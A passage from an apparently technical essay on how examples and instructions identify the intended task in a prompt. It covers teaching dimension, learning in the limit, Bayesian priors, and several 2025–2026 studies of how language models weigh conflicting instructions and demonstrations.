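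If the user picks settings at random, three examples identify the wiring only a third of the time. The first must not be the setting with everything off, which has a probability of 7/8. The second must be neither that setting nor a repeat of the first (6/8), and the third must not be any of the four sums of the first two (4/8). The product is 0.33. For $n$ random settings, where $n$ is at least three, the probability is

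$$(1-2^{-n})(1-2^{1-n})(1-2^{2-n}).$$

Alpay and Alakkad give the general formula for any number of unknowns, and another for the probability that the examples determine one particular query. For three switches, the two formulas give these figures:

| Random examples | Wiring identified | A given query determined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
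| 6 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The last column applies to every query except the one with everything off, whose answer is known from the start. A user who cares about only one query can usually stop giving examples earlier than one who needs the whole rule.

### Examples that a teacher chooses

Someone who knows the wiring can always reveal it in three examples by turning on each switch by itself, rather than picking settings at random. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) study this situation, in which a helpful teacher knows the intended rule and selects the examples. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that only the intended rule fits. The teaching dimension of a candidate class is the size of the smallest teaching set for the rule that needs the most examples. The examples must work for any learner whose guess fits them, which stops the teacher and learner from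 agreeing on a code in which, say, the choice of the first input gives away the rule.

Rules in the same class can need different numbers of examples. Suppose the only candidates are the animal rule, the outdoor rule and the "both" rule, which requires an animal and an outdoor setting. An X for the hiker in the meadow is enough to identify the outdoor rule, and an X for the bear in the museum is enough to identify the animal rule. The "both" rule needs two examples, a Y for the hiker and a Y for the bear, so the teaching dimension is two. If all sixteen sorting rules are candidates, every rule needs four examples, one for each type of sentence. A user who drew ten sentences at random would cover all four types only 78 percent of the time.

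In some classes, choosing examples takes little skill. Goldman and Kearns consider classes that are closed under exclusive-or, meaning that for any two rules in the class, the rule that outputs 1 exactly where they disagree is also in the class. The lamp wirings and the sixteen sorting rules both meet this condition. In such a class, any example that excludes one rival of the intended rule excludes at least half of those remaining. The number of examples therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, as long as the teacher avoids inputs whose answers the earlier examples already determine.

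Other classes take many more examples to teach. Suppose a company has 200 suppliers, and the rule is either to pay every invoice or to pay every invoice except those from one particular supplier. The user can teach any rule with an exception by showing one refused invoice. To teach that there is no exception, the user must show a paid invoice from each of the 200 suppliers, since each invoice excludes only one alternative rule. Goldman and Kearns prove that no class of this size can be harder to teach. They also show that removing the "no exceptions" rule from the class lowers the teaching dimension from 200 to one.

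A learner can avoid the 200 examples by assuming that the teacher is helpful. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes recursive teaching, which sorts the rules into layers. The first layer holds the rules that are easiest to teach, and each rule in a later layer only has to be distinguished from the rules that remain. The 200 rules with an exception form the first layer, and each takes one example. "No exceptions" is then the only rule left, and it needs no examples because a helpful user would have shown an exception if there were one. This works only if the user is helpful in that way, and the employee with the storage buckets may not have been.

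A separating example also works only if the learner can tell what each candidate rule implies for it. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, tested this with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model set to minimal reasoning. The five candidate rules were "multiple of 5", "multiple of 7", "multiple of 11", "multiple of 13" and "multiple of 17". The researchers first measured how often the model misjudged whether a number up to 1,000 fit each rule. They then gave it a single number that fit only one of the rules and asked which rule that was.

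Every such number identifies the rule equally well in principle, but numbers with a low rate of misjudgments led to the wrong rule less than 10 percent of the time, and often never. A teacher who ignored the misjudgments could choose numbers that led to the wrong rule more than half the time, including a few that always did. This link between misjudgments and wrong rules is not very surprising, because the question the model had to answer was close to plain arithmetic. The link was weaker in a second test, where the model needed two examples to find the rule. Telle and colleagues also note that stronger models make almost no mistakes on these divisions. Harder rules might still cause them to make mistakes.

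Mistakes of this kind can also cause a learner to discard the right rule permanently if it rejects rules at the first apparent mismatch. Telle and colleagues recommend instead counting how many examples each rule seems to fit and choosing the rule with the highest count.

### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Each rival of the intended rule differs from it on certain inputs. To rule out every rival, a teaching set must contain at least one of the inputs on which each rival differs. Computer scientists call the problem of finding the smallest such set the hitting set problem.

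Telle and colleagues also show the reverse, that any hitting set problem can be turned into a problem of choosing examples. The items become inputs, and each set becomes a rule that outputs 1 for its members and 0 for everything else. The intended rule outputs 0 for everything. An example then excludes a rule exactly when its input belongs to the corresponding set, so the inputs in a smallest teaching set form a smallest hitting set. A fast general method for finding the smallest teaching set would therefore solve every hitting set problem quickly.

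The hitting set problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Goldman and Kearns credit Shinohara and Miyano with proving that the teaching problem is also NP-complete. To guarantee an answer to just one query, whatever the labels turn out to be, the examples must separate every pair of candidate rules that disagree about that query. Alpay and Alakkad prove that finding the smallest such set of examples is NP-complete too, even when there are only two possible outputs.

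Trying every combination soon becomes slow, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five examples from a hundred. A faster method is to repeatedly pick the example that excludes the most remaining rivals, but this does not always find the smallest set. Suppose there are six rivals and three available examples. The first example excludes rivals 1, 2 and 3, the second excludes 4, 5 and 6, and the third excludes 1, 2, 4 and 5. The faster method picks the third example first because it excludes the most rivals, and then needs both of the others to exclude rivals 3 and 6. The first two examples would have been enough. Goldman and Kearns cite a proof that the number of examples this method uses is always within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

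A few unnecessary examples do little harm in a prompt, so the hardness result is seldom the main obstacle. The bigger problem is that both the exact method and the shortcut require a complete list of rival tasks, which a user seldom has.

### What correct behaviour alone cannot show

The examples so far have shown both what gets an X and what does not, but many prompts include only one kind. For instance, a user who pastes in ten good product descriptions shows the model no unacceptable ones.

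Suppose the user in the sorting example means the animal rule but supplies only sentences that get an X. These examples cannot exclude the "either" rule, because every sentence with an animal gets an X under both rules. In general, positive examples alone cannot identify a rule if another candidate accepts everything that rule accepts and more. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) therefore defines a "positive teaching dimension" only for rules that positive examples alone can identify.

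In 1967, E. Mark Gold studied whether an endless supply of examples would help. Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, distinguishes two ways of presenting a language (any set of strings). A "text" lists only strings in the language, in any order, and eventually includes every one. An "informant" goes through all strings and tells the learner which ones belong. The learner guesses the language after each string, and identifies it "in the limit" if its guesses are correct from some point on and never change. The learner isn't told when it has reached that point. The lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* compare this to science, where nothing ever confirms that a hypothesis is right.

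Gold proved that a text is not enough to learn even some very simple collections of languages. For example, suppose a shop either accepts orders up to some maximum size or has no maximum, and a learner sees only the sizes of accepted orders. A learner that can find every possible maximum must eventually guess "ten" when sizes one to ten keep repeating. An adversary can wait for that guess and then show an order for eleven, wait for the guess "eleven" and then show an order for twelve, and so on forever. Every size appears in this sequence, so it is a text for a shop with no maximum, yet the learner never stops changing its guess.

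Examples of refused orders remove the difficulty. The learner can guess that there is no maximum until it sees a refusal, and after that guess that the maximum is the largest order accepted so far. Its guess eventually becomes correct whether or not the shop has a maximum.

In Gold's text, every acceptable case eventually appears. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, drop that assumption and let an adversary show any infinite part of the language. Their example is a rule that allows every whole number except one. With a full text, a learner can keep guessing that the banned number is the smallest one it has not yet seen, and this guess will eventually become correct and stay correct. But if the banned number is odd and the adversary shows only even numbers, the learner can never find out which number it is. The rule that bans 7 and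 the rule that bans 9 differ only on those two numbers, neither of which ever appears, so $d$ is zero.

The learner can still obey the ban without knowing what it is. If its job is to produce new allowed numbers, it can simply go on producing even ones. Kleinberg and Wei prove that something similar is possible for any collection of languages that one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their algorithm limits itself to strings that several of the remaining candidates all allow, and after some finite time it makes no more mistakes. The price is variety. If the adversary shows a share $\alpha$ of the language, a suitable algorithm can guarantee to produce a share of $\alpha/2$, and no algorithm can guarantee more. (Both shares are lower densities, which measure how much of the language a set covers as one goes further and further down the list of its strings.)

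A model that answers requests can use this kind of caution less often, because the user chooses the input. Suppose a company shows a model a thousand refunds that its staff approved. The company never refunds gift cards, but none of the thousand requests involved one. The examples fit both "approve these requests" and "approve these requests unless they involve a gift card", and approving another ordinary refund is safe under either rule. When a customer asks for a refund on a gift card, the model has to approve it, refuse it or ask someone. One refused gift card refund among the examples would have excluded the first rule, although the model might still be unable to tell whether the reason was the gift card, the amount or the date.

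## What an instruction adds, and what happens when it disagrees with the examples

One sentence would settle the gift card question: "Never refund gift cards, whatever the amount or the date." An instruction can exclude many tasks at once, including tasks for which the user has no convenient example. In the terms of identification theory, it restricts the candidate class. If $R$ is the set of tasks that the instruction allows and $I(D)$ is the set that fits the demonstrations, the tasks that remain are those in both sets:

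$$R\cap I(D).$$

Assumptions about a user normally make conclusions less credible, under Manski's law of decreasing credibility. But the restriction an instruction adds comes from the user, so there is more reason to believe it.

### One task, several tasks or none

The labelled sentences about the duck and the researcher leave four of the sixteen sorting rules: the animal rule, the outdoor rule, "both" and "either". The user might add any of these instructions:

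| Instruction | Rules it allows | Rules that also fit the examples | Label for the bear in the museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The label depends only on whether there is an animal" | 2 | Animal | X |
| "Give wildlife scenes an X and everything else a Y" | 2 | Animal, both | Open |
| "Give indoor scenes an X and everything else a Y" | 1 | None | None fits |

The instruction about animals leaves open which label animals get, so it allows both the animal rule and its reverse. The duck example is labeled X, which rules out the reverse. Determining the task therefore takes both the instruction and the examples.

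"Wildlife scenes" could mean all scenes with an animal or only those with an animal outdoors. The hiker in the meadow gets a Y on both readings, but the bear's label depends on which reading is intended. Some instructions rule out nothing, such as the uninformative ones in AmbiBench, which omit the category that matters.

The instruction about indoor scenes requires a Y for the duck, which the user labelled X. No rule fits both the instruction and that label, so the user has made a mistake somewhere. They may have written "indoor" for "outdoor" or mixed up the labels, but the prompt does not show which.

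An empty overlap is at least a sign that something is wrong, but a mistaken instruction can also leave exactly one task, which looks like success. Suppose the user means outdoor scenes but writes "Give an X to sentences with an animal and a Y to all others", because every outdoor scene they can remember had an animal in it. Only the animal rule fits this instruction and the two examples, so the prompt point-identifies a task the user does not want. More examples with ducks in canyons would also fit that task. If the user also labelled the hiker sentence X, the overlap would be empty and the user could notice the mistake. A separating example is therefore worth including even when the instruction seems complete.

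### Gaps in instructions

Most correct instructions still allow more than one task. "Approve requests similar to these" could mean requests for the same product, at a similar price or with the same reason for return. "Write a reply of appropriate length" leaves the length to the reader. "Animal" can include people, as it does in biology. The researcher's Y excludes that reading, but the examples do not show whether a stuffed bear counts.

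An instruction also leaves open whatever it does not mention. Suppose the employee with the storage buckets writes "Create each bucket in the region nearest its owner". That settles the region, but if the command has ten other settings, each on or off, $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations remain, and the employee might object to nearly all of them. The two example commands probably fill in most of these settings without the employee having to think about them.

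Researchers who write instructions for tests have the same difficulty. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tests models on arithmetic with altered rules. One sample instruction is that "the digits 1 and 7 were exchanged". This turns 10 × 3 into 70 × 3, so the answer is 210, or 270 if the exchange also applies to the result. The paper's definition of the rule requires 270, but a sample prompt in its appendix gives 210. The researchers often add a note to the instruction saying that digit changes also affect the result.

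### A stated rule against 512 examples

MatheMagic also compares instructions with examples. It takes short calculations from school maths problems and applies one of nine rules, such as adding 5 to every result, reversing the digits of every number, or using "+" for multiplication. Each model answered five sets of 405 questions. In one condition it received the rule and no examples, and in another it received 512 worked examples and no rule.

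| Model | Rule alone | 512 examples alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 87.7% |

Most models did better with the rule alone. GPT-5 was the exception and needed only 64 examples to match its score with the rule. Some of its gain from further examples may have come from details that the stated rules left out.

About a fifth of the questions have the same answer under the altered rule as in ordinary arithmetic, so a model can get them right by ignoring the rule. Without those questions, Qwen2.5 72B's score with examples falls to 44.1 percent and its score with the rule stays the same, so the rule's advantage grows.

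Ambiguity in the 512 examples does not seem to explain the wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues used another model to turn the explanation given with each wrong answer into a small program, then tested whether the program reproduced every example in the prompt. If it did, the answer followed a rule that fitted the examples, though not the intended one. Counting such answers as correct raised GPT-5's score by 59 percentage points when the prompt had one example, but made almost no difference from 16 examples onwards.

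So the models with 512 examples usually had enough evidence and still failed to find the rule. One of the nine rules replaces the first number with a trigonometric value. Qwen2.5 72B scored 30.7 percent on it with 512 examples, and 99.6 percent when the prompt also stated the rule. An instruction can therefore help a lot even when the examples already rule out every other task, because the model no longer has to search for the one that fits.

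### Why examples should eventually outweigh an instruction

So far we have assumed that an instruction either allows a task or excludes it. But users sometimes write the wrong thing, so we can instead treat the instruction as evidence of the task they intend. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) proves that under this approach, the influence of an instruction at the top of a prompt vanishes as consistent demonstrations accumulate.

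The proof compares the probability of a wrong task with that of the intended one:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong task}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{intended task}\mid\text{prompt})}=A\times B.$$

The factor $A$ combines the weight that each task had beforehand with the evidence from the instruction and the new input. It does not grow with the number of demonstrations. The factor $B$ is a product with one term for each demonstration, and it shrinks exponentially as demonstrations of the intended task accumulate. After $N$ demonstrations, the model's probability for an answer differs from the probability under the intended task by at most

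$$\beta e^{-\alpha N},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants and $N$ is large enough.

For example, suppose an instruction makes the animal rule a thousand times as probable as the outdoor rule, but the user means the outdoor rule and mislabels one sentence in twenty. Each correctly labelled sentence about a hiker or a bear is then nineteen times as probable under the outdoor rule as under the animal rule. Three such sentences multiply the odds in favour of the outdoor rule by $19^3=6{,}859$, which outweighs the instruction and gives the outdoor rule a probability of about 87 percent.

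The theorem assumes a finite number of candidate tasks, each with some initial probability. The demonstrations must be independent draws from the intended task, and the instruction may change the odds only by a limited factor. If the instruction gave the outdoor rule a probability of zero, no number of examples with hikers could raise it.

The demonstrations must also come from a source that distinguishes the intended task from every other candidate. In the book where animals are always outdoors and people always indoors, each sentence is equally probable under the two rules. Every term in $B$ is therefore 1, so the choice between the rules depends on the instruction, however many sentences the user adds.

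The theorem assumes that the model is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, one that updates its probabilities exactly as the evidence warrants. Tong and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen3-235B-A22B with three-digit additions written with a multiplication sign, so that the answer to "123 × 456" would be 579. They treat the sign as a kind of instruction, and its influence on the output started high and declined as the number of demonstrations rose to 50.

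When each demonstration instead had a randomly chosen wrong symbol, the influence grew. The theorem for that case gives only an upper limit on the influence. Because this limit does not shrink to zero, the influence could last, but the theorem does not prove that it will, so the experiment is the better evidence.

MatheMagic gives a less favourable result for the theory. Misleading symbols still lowered a model's accuracy after far more examples than an ideal reasoner would need. After 512 examples in which ordinary operators had swapped meanings, Qwen2.5 72B scored about 44 percent. It scored 99.6 percent when letters replaced the operators, so that "5 A 4" stood for a sum.

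### Fifty answers that contradict an instruction

*Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests what models do when no task appears to fit both the instruction and the examples. The user's first message contains an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA" or to translate every question into Russian. The researchers then write the model's first 1 to 50 answers, which consistently follow a different pattern, such as answering "EU" or translating into French. The model then answers a new question itself.

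The researchers tested 13 models on five instructions that required a fixed word or sentence and eight that required fuller answers, such as translations, code or text in a certain style. The table gives the share of answers that followed the instruction, averaged over twelve conversation lengths.

| Model | Fixed word or sentence | Fuller answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
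| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 models | 27% | 43% |

For fixed words and sentences, four models, including GPT-5.2, followed the instruction at most half the time after one contrary answer, while Llama 3.3 70B followed it 95 percent of the time after fifty. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for this difference.

If the earlier answers demonstrate what the user wants, no task fits both them and the instruction, so the overlap is empty. If they are the model's mistakes, they aren't evidence of what the user wants, and the instruction still holds. A user who receives 43 French translations without complaining may want French, but silence after one is weak evidence.

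In one case, the instruction was to translate into Russian, but the 43 answers before the question were in French. Hermes-4 70B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, wrote that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction, and it translated the question into French.

Other results are harder to explain as guesses about what the user wants. In a different conversation, the same model's reasoning correctly settled on "USA", but it answered "EU". Camassa and Shiller also varied the form of the answers. When GPT-5.2 had to classify each question with a single word, it followed the instruction only 17 percent of the time. When it had to write a few sentences about a random animal after earlier answers about geography, it followed the instruction 94 percent of the time, and 79 percent with the two topics reversed. The instruction contradicts the earlier answers just as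 plainly in all of these conversations, so the difference probably comes from a tendency to copy repeated text.

In a further test, six models were told in advance that the researchers would write some of the answers and that the model should follow the instruction once they stopped. This removes any reason to treat the earlier answers as evidence of intent. Gemma-3 12B improved from 14 to 54 percent and Gemma-3 27B from 8 to 35 percent, but both still followed the pattern in many answers. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100 to 52 percent, which may be noise, since each combination of model and length had only 15 trials.

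Letting a model reason before answering helped more, raising GPT-5.2 from 57 to 92 percent on the fuller answers and Hermes-4 70B from 4 to 60 percent. The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87 percent of instructions to state that it loved being helpful or that the earth was round, but 6 percent of instructions to state the opposite.

Asking a model whether it will follow the instruction or the examples is an unreliable check. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14 percent of cases, but it did so in 93 percent. Asking also changed what some models did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally followed fixed-answer instructions 41 percent of the time, but only 14 percent after making a prediction.

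### A single sentence that reverses an instruction

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) instructed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, then measured which word it would use to complete a sentence. They tested 870 ordered pairs made from 30 words.

Their illustration uses "mouse" and "letter". Without an instruction, the model completes "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "mouse" 18 percent of the time and almost never with "letter". An instruction to interpret "letter" as "mouse" raises "letter" to 59 percent and lowers "mouse" to 2 percent. (These figures are averages over all the pairs.)

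The researchers then added a sentence between the instruction and the sentence to complete. Adding "The letter eats crumbs", which uses "letter" as the instruction requires, changed little. Adding "The mouse eats crumbs", which uses "mouse" in its ordinary sense, made "mouse" the preferred completion again. With the opposite instruction, to interpret "mouse" as "letter", adding "The letter eats crumbs" reversed the instruction's effect. Without any instruction, these sentences had almost no effect.

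The effect of the latest sentence therefore depended on how it related to the instruction. The model did not follow the instruction as a fixed rule or simply follow the latest sentence. Goworek and Dubossarsky compare this to a person who hears "Put the kettle on" and then "Do we have some orange juice left?", and concludes that the speaker may no longer want tea.

The comparison may be too generous to the model. The instruction is about how to interpret a word, but the test measures which word the model writes, so the instruction does not clearly require "letter" in the sentence about the cat. The researchers also told the model, on 56 pairs, not to change how it produced the words. The overall pattern was the same, which suggests that the model was responding more to associations between words than to the exact request. The study tested only this model, without written reasoning.

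### Examples that contradict one another

Demonstrations can also leave no task without any help from an instruction. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models calculations with a question mark in place of the operator. The operator could be addition, subtraction or multiplication. One of their prompts contains these examples:

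| Calculation | Answer | Operator that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ? 6 | 14 | Addition |
| 3 ? 5 | 8 | Addition |
| 7 ? 2 | 5 | Subtraction |
| 9 ? 4 | 13 | Addition |

No single operator fits all four, so the identified set is empty. But if one answer is a mistake, it must be the 5, and the answer to "6 ? 3" should be 9. Telle and colleagues recommend going with the majority, which also gives 9.

The four models tested, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 series, often did not do this. They had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Each prompt had four, six or eight examples, one of which was wrong. A second task used invented words for colours and objects. Across both tasks, the wrong example reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by up to 58. The size of the drop depended on the wrong example's position in the list, although that position contains no information about the task.

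When the wrong example turned a correct answer about operators into an incorrect one, the new answer used the wrong example's operator in 81 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Random guessing between the two incorrect operators would match it about half the time. These models treated the wrong example as evidence of the intended task, even though the other seven examples contradicted it.

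When every example follows a different rule, no rule has a majority. O'Brien and colleagues tested this case with Qwen2.5 14B, using questions where ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answer. The model used ordinary arithmetic 14.5 percent of the time after 64 examples of one altered rule, but 44.5 percent of the time after 64 examples of different rules. It reverted to the task learned in training more often when the prompt supported no single task.

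### Conflicts that go unmentioned

Models seldom point out that a prompt contradicts itself, at least when the contradiction is between two instructions, though a person who noticed it probably would. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 models instructions that could not all be followed. Counting key phrases, they found that at most 2.92 percent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions pointed out the conflict or hedged.

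The models were more likely to follow the first instruction when both were in the same message. They did so between 72 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with between 23 and 63 percent when the instructions were in separate messages. A later message can reasonably count as a change of mind, but the order of two lines in one message is much weaker evidence of what the user wants.

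*ConInstruct* (2025) also found that models often fail to acknowledge conflicting instructions. When prompted to look for conflicts and ask the user about them, the models did ask, but they also asked when there was no conflict. In the sorting example, a model prompted this way might ask the user about the duck even when the duck's label agreed with the instruction.

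## Why a model's prior decides between tasks that fit equally well

A model that answers without asking for clarification has to label the sentence about the bear in the museum X or Y, although the two labelled sentences favour neither. On one influential account, the model behaves as if it began with a prior, which assigns a probability to every candidate task, and updated it into a posterior as it read the prompt.

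*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains why ordinary training might produce this behaviour. During training, a model learns to predict the next word of a document, and it predicts better if it can work out what kind of document it is reading. A short biography, for instance, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Although the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" doesn't look like a normal biography, a model that has learned to recognise biographies can still infer that a nationality comes next, and answer "Polish".

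In symbols, the model's probability for an output is

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{tasks}}P(\text{output}\mid\text{task, prompt})\;P(\text{task}\mid\text{prompt}).$$

Each task contributes the output it would give, weighted by its posterior probability.

To test the idea, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text generated from five hidden patterns. The networks could infer a pattern from examples in a prompt, and their accuracy rose with the number of examples. Networks trained on a single pattern did not improve with more examples. Examples of a pattern missing from the training text did not help either, as expected if the networks were selecting among tasks learned in training. Xie and colleagues suggest that a language model might perform some unfamiliar tasks by combining familiar parts.

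### Why more ducks leave the odds unchanged

For two tasks, Bayes' rule is easiest to use as a statement about odds. Let $A$ be the animal rule, $O$ the outdoor rule and $D$ the demonstrations:

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(O\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(O)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid O)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the animal rule predicts the demonstrations than the outdoor rule does.

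Suppose a model considers only these two rules and assigns a prior probability of 90 percent to the animal rule and 10 percent to the outdoor rule, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. A duck in a canyon is equally likely to get an X under either rule, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand such examples leave the odds at 9 to 1.

When a user meant the outdoor rule, the model is therefore still 90 percent sure of the animal rule, and more examples that fit both rules will not change that. If nine in ten people who write such prompts mean animals, 90 percent is the correct figure, and a check across all users would find the model's confidence well calibrated. A model with no preference between the rules would be suitably unsure about the bear, but it would mislabel the bear for half of all users instead of a tenth.

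Many systems output only the most probable label, which hides how strong the prior is. Such a system labels the bear X every time, whether it gives the animal rule a probability of 90 percent or 51 percent.

Examples that separate the rules do change the odds. If users again mislabel one sentence in twenty, each sentence about a hiker in a meadow that is labelled X multiplies the odds in favour of the outdoor rule by 19. The table shows the result for the 10 percent prior and for a less favourable one.

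| Sentences about hikers in meadows, labelled X | Outdoor rule, starting at 10% | Outdoor rule, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 68% | 16% |
| 2 | 98% | 78% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% |

A mislabelled sentence shifts the probabilities as much as a correctly labelled one. If the user accidentally labels the first hiker sentence Y, the probability of the outdoor rule falls from 10 percent to 0.6 percent, and a correct label on the next hiker sentence only brings it back to 10 percent.

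The calculation assumes that the user's choice of sentences gives no evidence about the rule. Suppose instead that people who mean the animal rule pick an animal outdoors only 80 percent as often as people who mean the outdoor rule. Each sentence about a duck in a canyon is slight evidence for the outdoor rule, and ten of them reduce the 9-to-1 odds in favor of the animal rule to roughly even. Xie and colleagues prove that the inputs in a prompt, as well as the labels, can help reveal the task. A model can use this evidence only if it estimates fairly accurately how people choose examples.

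### A prompt can score as clear and settle nothing

Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, define the ambiguity of a prompt as one minus the posterior probability of its most probable task. "Albert Einstein was" is highly ambiguous by this measure because "German", "a physicist" and "wise" are all plausible continuations.

The prompt about ducks has an ambiguity of 0.1 if the prior is 90 to 10, and 0.01 if it is 99 to 1. The identified set is the same in both cases, so a low score can mean either that the prompt determines the task or that the model's prior already strongly favored one task.

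Jiao and colleagues also derive a condition under which examples are sure to help. If we ignore a term for how much the examples influence one another, each further example multiplies their limit on the error from ambiguity by $c\,\varepsilon$. Here $c$ is the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of any two tasks, and $\varepsilon$ depends on how ambiguous the query and the individual examples are:

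$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{1-a_{\text{query}}}\times\frac{a_{\text{example}}}{1-a_{\text{example}}}.$$

For the ducks, $c$ is 9 and both ambiguities are 0.1, so $c\,\varepsilon$ is about 1.1. The error limit shrinks only when this product is below 1, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement here, which agrees with the odds. Jiao and colleagues argue that an earlier theory left out imbalances in the prior and so wrongly implied that examples always reduce ambiguity.

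Their theorem also has a gap, because it assumes that the intended task is the one that already seems most probable from the query alone and from each example alone. It therefore applies to the nine users who meant animals but not to the tenth, who meant the outdoors.

### What GPT-3 assumed

The 90 percent in these calculations is invented, but researchers can observe which task a model favours. They can give it demonstrations that fit two tasks equally well, then test it on inputs where the tasks disagree. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) did this with the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

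In one of their prompts, every sentence labelled 1 was a positive film review and every sentence labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on either sentiment or topic. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then showed which of the two it was using. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight with each label, and each experiment used 1,200 test inputs and three sets of demonstrations.

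Both models generally labelled reviews by sentiment rather than by topic, length, punctuation or the presence of a word such as "food". When comments could be sorted either by toxicity or by another feature, such as the religion they mentioned, neither model used one much more often than the other.

The models differed when the usual task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The labels in the demonstrations fit that task, but they also fit whether the text came from a government document or from fiction. The original GPT-3 labeled new text by its source 88 percent of the time. Text-davinci-002 did so only 29 percent of the time, perhaps because its additional training had included similar inference tasks. The same demonstrations can therefore lead two models to perform different tasks. Si and colleagues could not say how these preferences arose in training.

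They then tried to make the models use the less usual feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, added an instruction, added an explanation to each demonstration, or changed eight of the 16 demonstrations to separating examples. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 used the intended feature when the usual task was again to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

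| Intended feature | No help | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations | Eight separating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 29% | 96% | 71% | 76% | 66% |
| Length of the second sentence | 27% | 23% | 34% | 54% | 40% |
| A negation such as "not" | 35% | 34% | 63% | 44% | 35% |
| Word overlap between the sentences | 39% | 36% | 35% | 42% | 52% |

Using meaningful labels was the most effective change when the intended feature was the source of the text, but it did not help with the other three features. Across all the experiments, the changes worked best when the model already leaned towards the intended feature or had no strong preference.

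The row for negation is hard to reconcile with ideal Bayesian reasoning. With 5 percent label noise, eight separating examples should multiply the odds in favour of negation by $19^8$, or about 17 billion. Even with 20 percent noise, the factor would be 65,536. Yet the examples had almost no effect. An instruction raised the figure to 63 percent, so the model could evidently detect negation fairly often when told to look for it. This suggests that the model used the evidence from the examples poorly, rather than starting with an extremely strong prior against negation.

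These models are several generations old, and a current model may have quite different preferences. Several studies have examined whether later models have a more general preference for simple rules over complicated ones.

### Whether models prefer simple rules

Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained small transformers on symbol sequences from two kinds of random process. Each symbol depended on only the previous one in the simple kind and on the previous three in the complex kind. A complex process can reproduce any simple one exactly, so a simple sequence is compatible with both. The trained transformers still used only the last symbol when the sequence was simple, and the last three when the sequence required it.

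Simple and complex sequences were equally common in training, so the networks did not prefer simple ones just because they had seen them more often. Deora and colleagues explain the preference in Bayesian terms. The complex kind includes far more possible patterns, so each pattern gets a smaller share of the probability.

They also gave GPT-4 strings of bits with labels that matched both the first bit and the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently followed the simpler rule, copying the first bit. The Bayesian explanation is that this rule has a higher prior. For strings of five bits, there are five rules that copy one bit and ten that take the majority of three. If the two kinds of rule are equally likely, and so are the rules within each kind, copying the first bit has a prior of 1 in 10 and the majority rule has a prior of 1 in 20. Examples that fit both rules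 don't change these 2 to 1 odds.

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect such a preference. It shows that training a model to predict the next word is equivalent to training it to compress data by predicting each item from the items before it. A learner does well at this only if it picks up the pattern early, which favours patterns that are simple for that learner. According to the paper, this training reduces both the error and the complexity of what the model learns from its context.

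A preference for simplicity can affect how a model handles an ordinary request. For the employee with the storage buckets, "keep everything in Japan" is a simpler rule than "put each bucket near its owner", so a model with this preference would put Margaret Richards's bucket in Japan, which may not be what the employee intended.

Other tests give less support to the idea that models favour simple rules. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and o3, incomplete descriptions of invented worlds and asked for hypotheses to explain some observations. To take a familiar case, "all rodents are mammals" could explain why various rats and squirrels are mammals, but so could one hypothesis about rats and another about squirrels. The models usually found the simplest explanation when only one fact was missing from a very small world.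 In more complicated worlds, they often gave explanations that fitted the observations but included unnecessary hypotheses, and sometimes just repeated the observations.

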